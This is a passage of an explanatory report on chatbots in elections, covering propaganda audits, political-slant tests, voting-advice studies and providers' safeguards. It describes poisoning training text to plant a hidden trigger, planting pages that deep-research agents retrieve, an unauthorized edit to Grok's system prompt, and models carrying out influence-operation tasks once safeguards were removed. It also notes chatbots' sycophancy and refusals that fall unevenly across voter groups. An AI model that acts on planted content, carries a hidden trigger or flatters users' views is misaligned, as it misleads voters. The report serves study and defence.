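Results from later tests also vary. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a joint test by NPR and NewsGuard, based on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. They asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Seven Chinese chatbots did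 much worse in a NewsGuard audit, also from August 2026. The table also includes an older NewsGuard audit, from Sadeghi (2024), in *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*.

| Test | Chatbots | False claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi, June 2024 | 10 | Russian | Repeated about a third of the time |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | From the Pravda network | Repeated about a third of the time |
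| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 4 | Pro-Kremlin | Repeated in 5% of answers |
| Huo, August 2026 | 6 | Russian, Chinese and Iranian | Mostly debunked |
| NewsGuard, August 2026 | 7, all Chinese | Pro-China | Not debunked 53% of the time |

The last figure isn't comparable with the others, because a chatbot that declines to answer fails to debunk the claim but doesn't repeat it. The table also can't show whether chatbots improved between 2024 and 2026, since no two rows use the same questions. All of these tests used claims already identified as false, so they provide little evidence of how chatbots handle a new false claim on its first day.

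### Planted pages and planted training text

A chatbot can repeat a false claim from web pages it retrieves or from the text its provider trained it on. The evidence for retrieval is much stronger. The Talarico claim must have come from retrieval, because no provider trains and releases a new model overnight on the previous day's posts. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports another case of retrieval. The source in that case was not disguised, since the outlet is publicly known to be under sanctions.

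Some fabricated articles have been found before any chatbot was seen repeating them. Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that copies the websites of real newspapers, registered three imitation news sites in May 2025 and left them unused for 17 months, until the weeks before elections in the United States and Israel. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) found that the sites' fabricated articles were already in Google's index and warned that chatbots, especially Grok, might cite them, but it doesn't report that any did. The posts promoting the sites drew little genuine engagement, despite an estimated 150,000 automated reposts.

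The evidence on tampering with training text comes from laboratories. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 altered documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models of several sizes. Larger models, trained on far more clean text, needed no more altered documents than small ones. This was surprising because the obvious assumption was that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text.

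The behaviour was very simple, though, as the models only produced gibberish after a particular phrase. Making a model repeat something false about a senator is a different task, because the training text also contains thousands of accurate pages about the same person, and providers filter what they collect and train the model further afterwards. There is no public evidence that a planted political claim has reached voters this way. The network's articles may well be in some models' training text, but that doesn't mean they have changed any answers.

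Asking again with web search turned off helps to show whether a falsehood came from the search results or from the model itself. A provider can deal with a retrieved falsehood quickly by excluding the site. A falsehood in the model takes longer to correct and also affects other companies' products built on that model.

### A government that paid openly

At least one government has paid for this kind of work under a publicly disclosed contract. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register and disclose their contracts. In September 2025 Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered a $6 million contract for work on behalf of Israel. The contract covers social media content for young Americans, as well as websites and other material meant to affect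 how GPT conversations frame their subject.

The filing is good evidence of what Israel was buying, but not of whether it worked. It contains no mention of falsehoods, and a government that publishes accurate pages under its own name is doing much the same as a campaign that improves its website. But the disclosure is in a Justice Department database, and a chatbot that cites one of the resulting pages won't necessarily tell voters who paid for it.

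### Research agents and pages that anyone can edit

Some chatbots offer a "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the extra searches often don't make the software harder to fool, because different searches on one topic keep returning the same few pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia.

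The researchers tested three open research systems with 176 questions on 11 topics. Pages that the public can write on made up 17–23% of everything the systems retrieved. The researchers then simulated adding a short recommendation for an invented product or business to one such page. They altered the search results before the systems received them, so nothing false went onto the real web. The altered page came up in 57–76% of runs. When it did, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the invented item.

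With typical values of 60% and 45%, one altered page would affect about 27% of all reports. In a tougher test of 460 questions about risky dietary supplements, one altered page led the software to recommend a made-up compound 10% of the time.

None of the topics was an election. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which about 30% of the citations in answers to political questions led to user-generated content, which would make politics more exposed than shopping. But Gardner's audit of close American races found that only 6% of citations were to social media. A false accusation against a candidate is also harder to plant than a restaurant tip, because it contradicts other pages and moderators have more reason to remove it. The risk is greatest for a minor candidate with a neglected Wikipedia entry and no press coverage, which is another example of a data void.

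Commercial attempts to plant content meant to manipulate AI answers are already happening outside the laboratory. After early publicity about the study, several online communities said they had been targets of such content and changed how they moderate posts.

### How well the proposed defences work

Zhang and colleagues tried blocking sources, filtering the model's input and checking its output. Removing all user-generated content stopped the attack but made the reports worse, since forums and Wikipedia hold a lot of useful information. Software that looks for anomalies did not reliably identify either the planted text or the reports it had affected.

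In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) report a much better result from GEO Defender, their defence against malicious generative engine optimization. One part re-sorts the search results before the model reads them. The researchers trained it on groups of three pages: an original, the same page rewritten to attract chatbots, and another relevant page. It learned to rank both unaltered pages above the rewritten one while keeping those two in the same order. The other part gives the model written advice on when to rely on a source. An AI system compiled this advice from earlier successes and failures.

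Across seven kinds of attack and five language models, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the models kept 94.1% of their use of legitimate evidence. Because most web pages are legitimate, even a 5.9% loss can exclude many of them. Suppose a chatbot would draw on 9,900 honest pages and also meets 100 manipulated ones. The defence would stop about 44 manipulations, and if the same loss applied to every honest page, the chatbot would stop using about 580 of them.

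The attacks in this study rewrote text without changing the facts, which creates a further problem in elections. They differ from ordinary search optimization in the writer's intent, but software can examine only the text. A first-time candidate who tidies up a campaign page could drop in the ranking for the same reason as a manipulator, while a sitting senator with years of press coverage would lose nothing.

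GEO Defender would also have been little use against the Talarico video, since it demotes pages written to appeal to chatbots and cannot determine whether an accusation is true. Brandt proposes a simpler remedy in which chatbots warn users when information on a question is limited or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. This would suit a data void much better, because the chatbot would only need to check how old a claim is and how many independent sources report it, without judging who is lying. The effect of such warnings on voters is still unmeasured.

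## Testing a chatbot for political slant of its own

A chatbot can favour one side even when no campaign or foreign state has influenced the pages it draws on. Political slant is a systematic difference in how a chatbot treats political sides, so a single unfair answer doesn't prove it. Different tests can also find opposite slants. Zhang and Xiao cite research that found GPT-4o closest to Germany's left-leaning parties, while a later study found that Gemini recommended the far-right AfD too often.

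### How a slant arises

A party that publishes a lot online, or that journalists cover constantly, takes up more of a model's training text regardless of how many people vote for it, and the model may mention it more readily. Publishers who block AI companies from collecting their articles further skew the text's coverage of parties.

Human ratings can give a model a slant that nobody intended. If the people comparing its replies tend to prefer those that match their own views, the model learns that preference.

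Providers also choose values deliberately. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company rewards in training, including answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and acknowledging the importance of traditional values alongside more progressive views. Companies make these choices under political pressure. When Anthropic published the list, the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI", Fortune (2025) reported.

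The system prompt can strengthen or override what the model learned in training. Anthropic found that the prompt can substantially affect how even-handed the answers are.

Chatbots tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, as their answers to self-described Democrats and Republicans in VoteGEO-Bench suggested. Researchers call this sycophancy. A tester who always writes from the same viewpoint could mistake it for a slant towards one party.

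### Grok and the changed instruction

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Many of them had asked about something else, such as a baseball player's salary.

xAI explained the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that this violated its policies, but didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

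Users noticed within hours because the claims appeared in conversations about baseball. An instruction that applied only to questions about one Senate candidate would have been much harder to notice. Publishing the prompt helps, but outsiders still have to trust that the published version is the one in use. A provider's pre-release tests can't detect changes made afterwards.

### Four kinds of test

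The oldest method is to give the chatbot a political questionnaire, such as the Political Compass, and see where its answers place it. Researchers in Denmark gave models a newspaper's candidate test from the 2022 general election, and the models' answers fell in the centre or to its left, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Questionnaires are cheap and easy to repeat, but voters rarely ask a chatbot to tick "agree" or "disagree". A model whose answers lean left may still describe a conservative candidate fairly. Zhang and Xiao cite work on Swiss referendums in which the slant did not always carry over to concrete voting decisions.

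Paired prompts are closer to how people ordinarily use chatbots. The tester makes the same request from two opposing sides and compares the replies. This detects unequal effort, but it can miss a slant in answers to neutral questions or in which subjects the chatbot raises.

In a voting-advice test, the tester describes a voter and asks the chatbot which party it recommends. This measures what matters most in an election, but the tester needs an independent way to decide which party is the right answer. These tests also miss any slant in conversations where the chatbot doesn't recommend a party.

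The remaining method is to ask users. Harrison (2025), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which Americans rated chatbots' answers on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models, and prompting the models to be more neutral made people trust them more. The agreement between the parties is important because, if only Republicans had perceived a slant, they might simply have disliked the answers. But users may rate an accurate answer as slanted because the facts favour one side, and they can't see what the chatbot left out.

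### Scoring one pair of prompts

Suppose a state is voting on a higher minimum wage. A tester asks a chatbot to write a persuasive case for the measure, then starts a new conversation and asks for a persuasive case against it. The table shows how two invented replies score on the three criteria Anthropic uses.

| Criterion | Reply for the measure | Reply against the measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
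| Even-handedness: similar depth, effort and evidence | Three full paragraphs, four pieces of evidence | Four bullet points, one piece of evidence | Fail |
| Opposing perspectives: acknowledges the other side | No | Yes, in two sentences | 1 of 2 replies |
| Refusals | Wrote the case | Wrote the case | 0 of 2 replies |

The pair fails on even-handedness, even though the chatbot refused nothing and every statement may be true. The difference in the second row is subtler, since the chatbot included points for the other side only in the case it wrote for the measure's opponents.

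If a tester runs 1,350 pairs, the number in Anthropic's test, and 1,283 of them pass, the score is 95%. If the 67 failures hurt both sides about equally, the chatbot sometimes makes mistakes but is not slanted. If 60 of them hurt conservatives, it is slanted. The score is the same either way, so an auditor should also ask for the number of failures that hurt each side.

### The providers' own scores

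Anthropic's pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the replies. The results from November 2025 were:

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

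GPT-5 might have scored higher with the instructions it gets in ChatGPT, so its ranking below Claude is uncertain. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A model can therefore treat both sides alike even if it usually presents only the side the user asked for.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% in April 2026. With about 1,350 pairs, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. These scores don't necessarily apply to the models Anthropic has released since.

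OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each written in five versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
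- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

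OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If politics makes up 0.5% of replies, roughly the share that Free Systems found in conversations with Claude, up to 2% of political replies could be biased under OpenAI's estimate.

OpenAI left web search out of its test. Anthropic tested only single replies, mainly on American politics. Neither test therefore covers the typical election conversation, in which the chatbot searches the web for information about two local candidates and the voter asks several follow-up questions.

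### When a company grades its own model

A provider that tests its own chatbot chooses the questions, the settings and the definition of a good answer, and can train the model to do well on those criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI also used their own models to grade the answers in their tests, and those models might favour replies written in their own style.

Anthropic's results are somewhat reassuring on this last point. Its grader scored two competitors slightly higher than Claude. In a check with other graders, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. But graders can often agree by chance when most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

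The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one merely noted that the issue was complex, or in which one side got clearly better arguments. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Claude's standard seems better for voters, but Llama's low score depends partly on which model did the grading.

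Outsiders can check Anthropic's results because the company has published its prompts and the grader's instructions. It is also working with three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations. OpenAI's report gives only examples and a simplified version of the instructions, so outsiders cannot repeat its test exactly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) mentions the evaluation but gives no new scores. No independent group seems to have published a full repeat of either test, so the best outside evidence comes from audits of voting advice.

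### Japan: left-wing voters and the Communist Party

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested five models in the last week before Japan's February 2026 election. It used 25 questions, which VoteGEO-Bench later reused. Two questions on each of 12 issues expressed opposing opinions, and one further question expressed no opinion. The study combined these questions with 44 personas that varied by gender, region, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The models had web search and had to pick one of 11 parties, giving 36,300 answers in total.

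The recommendations depended heavily on the voter's opinion and hardly at all on the persona. A voter who opposed amending the constitution was 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to get a recommendation for the Japanese Communist Party than one who gave no opinion. The Social Democratic Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi also oppose amendment, and on every issue where the Communists took a left-wing position, at least one other party took the same one. The models placed these voters on the correct side of politics but kept recommending the Communists over other parties on that side.

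When prompts included no opinion, the models showed no general lean to the left. Three of them recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party in 41% to 50% of answers, and the other two refused more than half the time.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the web. The Communist Party's site and newspaper are open to AI companies' software, while major Japanese newspapers block it, and models often classified the party's newspaper as independent journalism. Results in their appendix cast doubt on this explanation. When they turned web search off, the effect of left-wing opinions barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 (42 points without search and 43 with it) or GPT-5.4 (60 and 56), though it weakened considerably for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Grok relied mainly on national newspapers, yet favoured the Communists at least as strongly as the other models.

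Most of these models therefore probably acquired the preference in training. The party's open website may still be the cause, if its pages were in the training text. The prompt could also be the cause, since it listed the Communists ahead of both Reiwa and the Social Democrats. Miyazaki and Hall don't report shuffling the list, a simple check that any voting-advice audit should include.

### Europe: different parties in different countries

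The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids before the October 2025 election and gave the main results in *AP warns* (2025). For *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the opinions of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* describes more than 1,200 queries by researchers at the Open University of Catalonia, such as whom to vote for if worried about unemployment. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) counted the parties and politicians mentioned in answers to neutral questions before the 2024 European Parliament election.

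| Audit | Chatbots | Parties favoured or overrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, Netherlands | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat | Far-right PVV (30% of recommendations) and left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA (25%) |
| Atkinson and Saproza, Germany | Gemini 3 Flash | Far-right AfD (29%, against 19% in a model using experts' ratings of the parties) |
| XYZ, Spain | Several popular chatbots | Centre-left PSOE |
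| Damião and colleagues, five EU countries | ChatGPT, Copilot | Radical right (mentions by ChatGPT, not recommendations) |

The Dutch results are better described as chatbots sending voters to the best-known party on the voter's side of the political spectrum than as the simple left-wing lean that chatbots are commonly believed to have. Euronews (2025) reports that the testers used the same number of voter profiles for each of the 15 parties in parliament. Perfect matching would therefore have sent about 13% of the profiles to any two parties, but the chatbots sent 56% to just two, and one chatbot sent them more than 80%. The authority said that the bias was an unintended consequence of how chatbots work, according to The Jakarta Post (2025).

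Gemini made a similar mistake in Germany. Most of its extra recommendations for the AfD went to people whom the expert model matched with other parties on the right, the CDU/CSU or the FDP. On the left, Gemini recommended the SPD to most of the voters whom the expert model matched with Die Linke. Die Linke got 2% of Gemini's recommendations and 5% of the expert model's. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that heavily covered parties may be better represented in the training text, but they can't confirm it.

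Such errors matter most for small parties. Gemini hardly ever recommended the BSW, which missed the 5% threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 10,000 votes in that election.

The German study also found benefits. For just over half the voters, Gemini's choice matched their opinions better than the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it matched them worse. People with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most. But the test covered only taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change. A voter may have good reasons to vote against their position on those three, such as a candidate's honesty.

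Counting mentions alone can mislead. In the Spanish audit, the chatbots mentioned the conservative Partido Popular most often but explicitly recommended it in fewer than 30% of cases.

Eva Simon of the rights group Liberties reports that ChatGPT and Gemini gave unreliable advice in Hungary's 2026 election. They sometimes suggested parties that weren't running, according to GMX.

### Whether a slanted chatbot changes minds

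In most of the persuasion experiments described earlier, researchers told a chatbot to win an argument. With a slanted assistant, the user only wants help, and the slant affects the help they get. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot while forming opinions on little-known policies and dividing a city's spare money among services such as welfare and policing. People moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it was the opposite of their own party's.

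In an earlier experiment, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest one answer. The assistant affected both what its users wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Damião and colleagues cite older experiments in which biased search rankings shifted the voting intentions of up to 20% of undecided voters.

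These effects are larger than the effect of the eight-week covert campaign on basic income, probably because the slant was in help people had asked for. But the tasks were artificial and covered subjects on which people had little information or no firm view, so they resemble low-profile contests more than a presidential race.

A chatbot that helps voters compare parties without taking a side seems to have much less effect on their choice. Velez, Green and Sevi summed up the result of their 2025 experiment in their paper's title: *Chatbot Voting Advice Applications inform but seldom sway young unaligned voters*.

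### What neutrality should mean

All of these tests depend on some idea of a neutral answer, and Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Even counting how often a chatbot mentions each party requires choosing a baseline. Suppose four parties have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in the polls, and the smallest gets 18% of the mentions. It is overrepresented compared with the polls, but underrepresented if every party should get an equal 25%. For this reason, Damião and colleagues compared mentions with past election results, polls and news coverage.

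Anthropic's main measure of slant is whether Claude treats both sides with the same depth and effort. This is a good standard for questions of value, such as how to weigh economic growth against climate protection. It works badly when one side's claim is false, because equally strong cases would then mislead the reader. Anthropic therefore also asks Claude to be accurate, but its even-handedness score doesn't measure accuracy.

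Andrew Hall puts accuracy and judgment first. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, he argues that companies' fear of seeming biased has made their models repeat political claims instead of evaluating them, as when a chatbot treats a party newspaper like any other source. But somebody has to decide which claims are settled, and a provider that decides wrongly misleads all its users at once. OpenAI's standard is that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. Edwards, in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (2025), objects that the company's test doesn't really measure objectivity, despite the company's language. Most of the five faults the test measures concern tone and balance, and none is factual error.

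The Dutch authority would prefer that voters not use chatbots for voting advice at all. Refusing to recommend anyone avoids the errors in the audits, but chatbots can refuse some groups of voters more often than others. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini refused 21% of voters with right-wing opinions and 16% of those with left-wing ones, and about 38% of those who wanted fewer foreign workers. Chatbots also tend to drop their refusals. In a test for the Welsh election, some at first declined to say whom to vote for, but all six eventually recommended a party to at least one fictional voter, according to the BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*.

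A complete refusal would also take useful advice away from people who follow politics least, the group that gained most in the German study. Erikson (2026) makes a similar case in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* for regulation that considers both the benefits and the harms of the advice. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, an online voting aid, has recommended parties for years by comparing a user's answers with the parties' own, and it publishes its method, so critics can dispute how it weighs the issues. A chatbot could be similarly open by listing the positions it compared and every party that fits about equally well, which would have shown Japanese voters that the Communists were not their only match.

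## Judging the providers' election safeguards

Providers can reduce a model's political slant, but most of their election safeguards deal with misuse and wrong voting information. They write usage rules, train models to refuse harmful requests, scan conversations for violations and investigate suspicious accounts. They also supply official voting information and restrict political ads. Anthropic's models refused almost every openly harmful election request in the company's tests. There is much less evidence that these safeguards protect an ordinary voter who asks about two candidates. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's plan for the 2026 midterms describes a defence against campaigns that write web pages for chatbots to repeat.

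The companies were under pressure from both parties. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wrote to them in March 2026 with recommendations for countering deceptive election content, while critics on the right accused them of building models biased against conservatives (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). In October, senior Democratic lawmakers asked AI developers and social media companies for stronger safeguards (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*).

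### Usage rules

OpenAI's rules on campaigning are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers text, sound and images, includes implied advocacy, and applies to every user, even a supporter acting alone. Among the banned uses are:

- campaign emails, texts, robocalls and social media posts
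- messages tailored to particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews them before they go out
- deciding which voter should get which message
- campaign chatbots that talk with the public
- fake endorsements, testimonials and letters from voters

Campaigns can still use ChatGPT for internal work, such as summarizing polls, planning events and analysing data. They can also use it to help draft a speech, as long as a person delivers it. OpenAI says it set the limits to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Bernard points out that the formal policy is broader and bans "any use" for political campaigning, so a campaign manager who read only that policy might conclude that it forbids using ChatGPT even for a budget spreadsheet.

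Anthropic judges election-related uses of Claude mainly by whether they deceive people. It forbids using Claude to run deceptive campaigns, create fake digital content to influence political debate, commit voter fraud, interfere with voting systems or mislead people about how to vote. But it treats requests for campaign material as legitimate and holds that Claude should fulfil them.

The table applies both companies' rules to three borderline requests. The verdicts for Anthropic are based on its April 2026 summary of its rules. Anthropic updated its usage policy before the midterms, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026), so a campaign would need to check the current text.

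| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A school board candidate wants a speech, and then an email version for 3,000 supporters | Allows the speech, probably forbids the email | Allows both if they are honest |
| A candidate for Congress wants a chatbot, clearly labelled as AI, to answer voters' questions on the campaign website | Forbids it | Probably allows it |
| A campaign for governor wants 200 web pages answering questions that voters may ask chatbots | Probably forbids it | Probably allows honest pages under the campaign's name, but not pages posing as independent local news |

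The email is the hardest case to judge under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI lists campaign emails as a banned use, but it also lets campaigns use its tools for "everyday writing", and a mailing of 3,000 is small. The candidate could also ask for the speech and paste it into an email, probably without OpenAI ever knowing.

OpenAI bans public-facing campaign bots of any kind, so it would prohibit the website chatbot even with an AI label. The label matters a great deal under Anthropic's rules, because a bot that posed as a human volunteer would be deceptive.

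The third request is a small version of the plan that Visigent pitched to Mike Minogue. OpenAI could close the account of a campaign that used ChatGPT to write the pages. But the campaign could hire writers or use another company's model, and ChatGPT could still find and cite the finished pages. Usage rules wouldn't prevent this because they cover what people do with a chatbot, while GEO influences its answers through the pages it reads.

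Google bans content that misleads voters about how, when or where to vote, but its midterm plan doesn't address whether a campaign may write its messages with Gemini. Bernard found in June that Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, that Meta's election statement contained nothing about safeguards for its Meta AI chatbot, and that xAI had no clear election policy. A campaign that one provider turns away can therefore often use another.

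### Training models to refuse

Some of these rules are hard for a model to apply because it usually has access to only one conversation at a time. A request for a campaign email looks the same whether ten people or a million will receive it, so the model can't detect a breach of OpenAI's rule on scale. Deception can be just as hard to detect. If a user asks for a short statement by a nurse in Tucson who supports a ballot measure, the nurse may be real, a character in a play or a fake endorser.

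Models do not necessarily refuse to attempt political persuasion either. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 and the other models almost never declined to argue for a side. This didn't break OpenAI's campaigning rule, since the topics were policies rather than candidates or ballot measures, but a campaign would need to give its bot instructions very similar to those in the experiments.

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of how its models handle election misuse. In April 2026, it reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main test had 600 prompts, based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content or help with civic projects. A model passed by refusing the harmful requests and helping with the legitimate ones. Without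 the legitimate requests, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, which would make it useless to voters.

A second test simulated influence operations. Over several turns, the tester followed the steps a real operator might take to create fake personas or fabricated content. A third test used over 200 questions about the midterms, each in three versions, to check whether the models searched the web. The table shows the scores as failures.

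| Test | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 harmful and legitimate requests | 100% appropriate: no failures | 99.8% appropriate: about 1 failure |
| Simulated influence operations | 94% appropriate: 6 failures per 100 | 90% appropriate: 10 failures per 100 |
| Web search on midterm questions | 92% searched: about 50 of 600 did not trigger a search | 95% searched: about 30 of 600 did not |

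A perfect score on 300 harmful prompts is a strong result, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Anthropic doesn't explain whether Sonnet's one failure was granting a harmful request, which would be a safety problem, or refusing a legitimate one, which would be an inconvenience for one user.

The simulated operations are a better guide to a determined opponent, who can start again after a refusal. Suppose each attempt independently has a 6% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. With a 10% chance per attempt, it is about 65%. Real attempts may not be independent, because a model that refuses a request once may refuse it every time. But an operator can learn from each refusal, which a fixed test doesn't capture. Anthropic didn't publish the number of simulated conversations, so the margin of error is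 unknown, and the difference between 90% and 94% may be due to chance.

These scores probably understate the protection on Claude's own website, where a system prompt and extra monitoring supplement the model's training. But software that another company builds on Claude has its own system prompt, and a professional operation is more likely to use software than to type into a website.

Before releasing Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. With the usual training and safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic then removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, and these two completed more than half of the tasks, unlike the older models it tested. Anthropic judged that the two would still need substantial human direction.

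So the newer models are more capable of running such an operation, and their refusals are the main thing preventing it. A provider can maintain those refusals in a model it runs on its own computers, but not in one whose files are public, because users can retrain that model to remove them.

Anthropic released newer models before the election, and the April scores may not apply to them. OpenAI's and Google's midterm plans include no scores for election misuse, so it's impossible to rank the three companies. A provider shouldn't look worse than its competitors just because it published its failures.

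### Detecting violations automatically

Some harmful requests get past the model's training, so providers also scan conversations with classifiers, programs that estimate whether a conversation breaks a rule. Unlike the model, a provider can combine information from many conversations, so it can recognise an account that asks for 500 slightly different campaign texts much more easily than one that makes a single request.

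Violations seem to be very rare in ordinary use. Anthropic estimated in October that about 0.002% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app broke its election rules. That is about five conversations in its sample of 250,000, so the true rate could easily be less than half or more than twice the estimate. Anthropic also described misuse as rare in its December review of the midterms.

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean little harm, since one conversation can produce text for hundreds of fake accounts. The estimate also counts only violations that Anthropic's analysis recognised in the consumer app. It might miss a skilled operator who disguised each request as ordinary marketing.

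Violations of election rules are hard to detect automatically because they are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million conversations, and 200 of them (0.002%) break the rules. A classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 legitimate conversations. It therefore flags 180 violations and about 10,000 legitimate conversations, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Closing every flagged account would punish thousands of people who had only asked about politics. Making the classifier less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more violations.

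For this reason, a claim that a classifier "catches 90% of misuse" means little without the rate of false alarms. Anthropic has published neither rate for its election classifiers. It uses the classifiers alongside a threat intelligence team, whose investigators can look at an account's whole history before acting.

### Investigating influence operations

Since February 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the operations it finds. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned, both probably run from China. Both groups tried to influence American political debates five months before the midterms, though neither promoted a candidate.

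The first group wrote comments and made images blaming AI data centers for rising electricity bills. Its operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second group attacked US tariffs and technology policy. It asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping.

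Neither operation seems to have reached many people. The first posted on several social media platforms, but OpenAI found no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. OpenAI put the second in Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread. This rating means the operation stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. Most of its posts drew little or no visible engagement.

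The investigation also shows that providers can see how an operation is planned, while social networks normally see only the finished posts. The operators used ChatGPT to edit internal work reports that described their aims and how they planned to avoid detection on Facebook.

ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but wrote the comments about electricity prices. Many Americans sincerely hold the view those comments expressed, so no single comment was recognisable as propaganda. OpenAI could recognise the operation only from the accounts' wider behaviour.

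OpenAI's previous threat report described a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to use ChatGPT to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister. The plan was closer to electoral politics, but it still targeted a leader's reputation rather than a particular vote.

Other providers have published less about such operations. In October, Anthropic reported acting against a foreign-run network that had tried to use AI to fabricate news, according to The News International. Bernard noted that Google's latest bulletin on influence operations mentioned none that used Google's AI products. Google may have found none or left them out. Microsoft's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the European Union's disinformation code, commits the company to sharing information about operations that move between platforms.

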